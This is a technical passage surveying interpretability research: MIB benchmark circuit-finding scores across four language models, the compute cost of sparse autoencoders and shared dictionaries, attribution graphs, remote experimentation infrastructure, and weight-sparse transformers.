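*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. One part tests methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1 percent, then larger shares up to the whole model. It measures each circuit's logit difference on the scale used for activation patching, where the fully corrupted model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. The next table gives the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1 for the John-and-Mary task, so lower is better.

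| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
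| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Exact patching takes the most compute of any method and performs best on GPT-2 small, but in Qwen, a model four times as large, it does far worse than its own approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they used fewer prompts, since the method is so slow, and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The second problem doesn't depend on model size. In a model they trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching was worse than random scores at separating the circuit's connections from the rest.

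The three best methods can't be separated on GPT-2 small, where they score 0.02 or 0.03, but in Qwen their scores range from 0.03 to 0.49. The methods in the last two rows are also tied on GPT-2 small, but in Llama attribution patching with average activations is nearly perfect, while information flow routes, which use no corrupted prompts, do worse than chance. Integrated gradients, which was designed to fix a fault in attribution patching, does well at every model size. So GPT-2 small is useful for ruling out bad methods, but a good score there doesn't show that a method will work on larger models.

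The comparison covers only one task because GPT-2 small can't do the others. It correctly answered 6 percent of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions, at most 9 percent of the arithmetic questions, and 3 percent of the school science questions.

Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B correctly answered all of those multiple-choice questions, which ask for the colour of an object whose colour the prompt has just stated. The test differs from the one Lieberum and colleagues used, but it requires much the same skill, which the 7B Chinchilla lacked. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected that this skill appeared late because such questions were rare in the training text, and the results from the newer small models are consistent with that explanation. Mueller and colleagues also found strong evidence that these models and Llama first work out the position of the right answer and then look up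 its label, so an account that began with a 70-billion-parameter model also proved useful for models small enough to run on one GPU.

The other part of the benchmark tests ways of locating a single piece of information, such as the position of the right answer. The researcher patches only the located part of an activation and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues compared features from ready-made dictionaries with single dimensions of the activations and with directions trained on examples of that information. For answer position in Gemma-2 2B, the average scores across layers were 48 percent for dictionary features, 56 percent for single dimensions and 79 percent for trained directions. Dictionary features were no better than single dimensions overall. The scores don't reflect one advantage of dictionary features, which is that nobody had to know in advance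 what to look for. Mueller and colleagues did not run this comparison on GPT-2 small, so it can't show whether tests on small models would have revealed the same weakness.

### The cost of dictionaries

Researchers who download GPT-2 or Pythia skip the training, but sparse autoencoders brought it back. A dictionary with 98,304 features for GPT-2 small's 768-number stream needs a matrix to read the activations and another to rebuild them, or

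2 × 768 × 98,304 ≈ 151 million weights

This is more than the 124 million weights in GPT-2 small, for a single layer. Training it on 300 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about three days at a trillion operations a second and takes hours on a research GPU. The computation grows with the number of features times the amount of text, and Templeton and colleagues found that the best dictionaries need more of both as the available computing power grows. Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. If it were 4,096, the largest dictionary would have about 275 billion weights, more than GPT-3.

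Researchers addressed this by sharing trained dictionaries, as they had already done with models. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Training the set took more than 15 percent of the compute used to train the 9B model, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Few universities could have afforded either. Llama Scope, also from 2024, does the same for Llama-3.1 8B. Because both sets were available, Mueller and colleagues did not have to train any dictionaries of their own.

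Ready-made dictionaries cover only the models and layers that someone else chose. They also leave out the connections between features, which researchers need to trace a circuit. To find these connections, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to re-examine GPT-2 small's year-comparison circuit.

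Anthropic developed the idea into attribution graphs, which it applied to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoders, and keep the part they fail to reproduce as a separate error term.
2. Run the model on a prompt and freeze its attention patterns and the scale factors of its normalisation.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logits. With the patterns frozen, these contributions simply add up.
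4. Remove the weakest connections, group similar features, and test the resulting picture by changing features in the real model.

Attribution graphs hold the model's attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021 to read attention-only models. Whatever the model's size, the graph therefore does not explain why a head attended where it did. Each graph also describes only one prompt. In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open tool for making these graphs, which at first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. Users can also run it on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, without their own GPU.

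The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers experiment on large open models without needing the memory to load them. It keeps the models loaded on shared servers, so many people can use one copy of a model such as Llama-3.1 405B, which takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per weight. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with a library called NNsight, which sends the instructions to the server. The server changes or saves the chosen activations during the run and returns only what the researcher asked for. Large sweeps still need just as many runs, and NDIF can host only models whose weights are open.

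### Small models trained to be readable

Instead of separating the unrelated things a neuron responds to after training, researchers can try to train a model whose neurons each respond to only one thing. Anthropic tried this first and gave up, because neurons still responded to several unrelated things even when its team forced them to be active rarely, in the extreme case only one at a time.

Bricken and colleagues use a single neuron that can only be on or off to explain why training can favour less interpretable neurons even without superposition. The text contains four equally common and mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model is certain of the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to the first two features,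 the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The second neuron is harder to interpret, but training favours it because its loss is lower.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance on simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

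One of these tasks was closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. A person can check each step from a handful of weights, which isn't possible for the circuits in GPT-2 small.

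However, weight-sparse models need far more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and the team could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and more interpretable, so size by itself wasn't the obstacle. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's later test on a sparse story model suggests that even weight-sparse models are only partly readable.

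Gao and colleagues tried to use readable sparse models to help explain ordinary ones. They trained each sparse model together with bridges, which are small learned maps between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model at each layer. A researcher can find a meaningful signal in the sparse model, change it, and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. In their examples, the ordinary model's predictions shifted roughly as expected. They called these results preliminary, and the ordinary models were also small. A bridge shows only that the two models' activations correspond, so the ordinary model could still compute the same signal in a different way.

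### Where the methods stand in late 2026

Patching and its gradient-based approximations have held up best. They work on any model whose activations a researcher can access, and the exact versions are limited more by compute than by flaws in the method. Dictionary learning also scaled, in that it finds recognisable features in commercial models, but confidence in what those features mean has declined. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simple classifiers trained directly on activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers using the autoencoders' features. Barez and colleagues list several failure modes of dictionary learning, including dead and duplicate features, features that split or absorb each other, and features that change with the random seed. They doubt that current mechanistic methods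 are enough to catch the dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

Size may not be the main difficulty in analysing the circuits of large models. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that within the Qwen-2.5 family, the circuits for recalling facts became more concentrated above a certain size, and a single bottleneck carried the computation. If this is common, researchers with access to the activations may find some circuits more easily in large models than in small ones.
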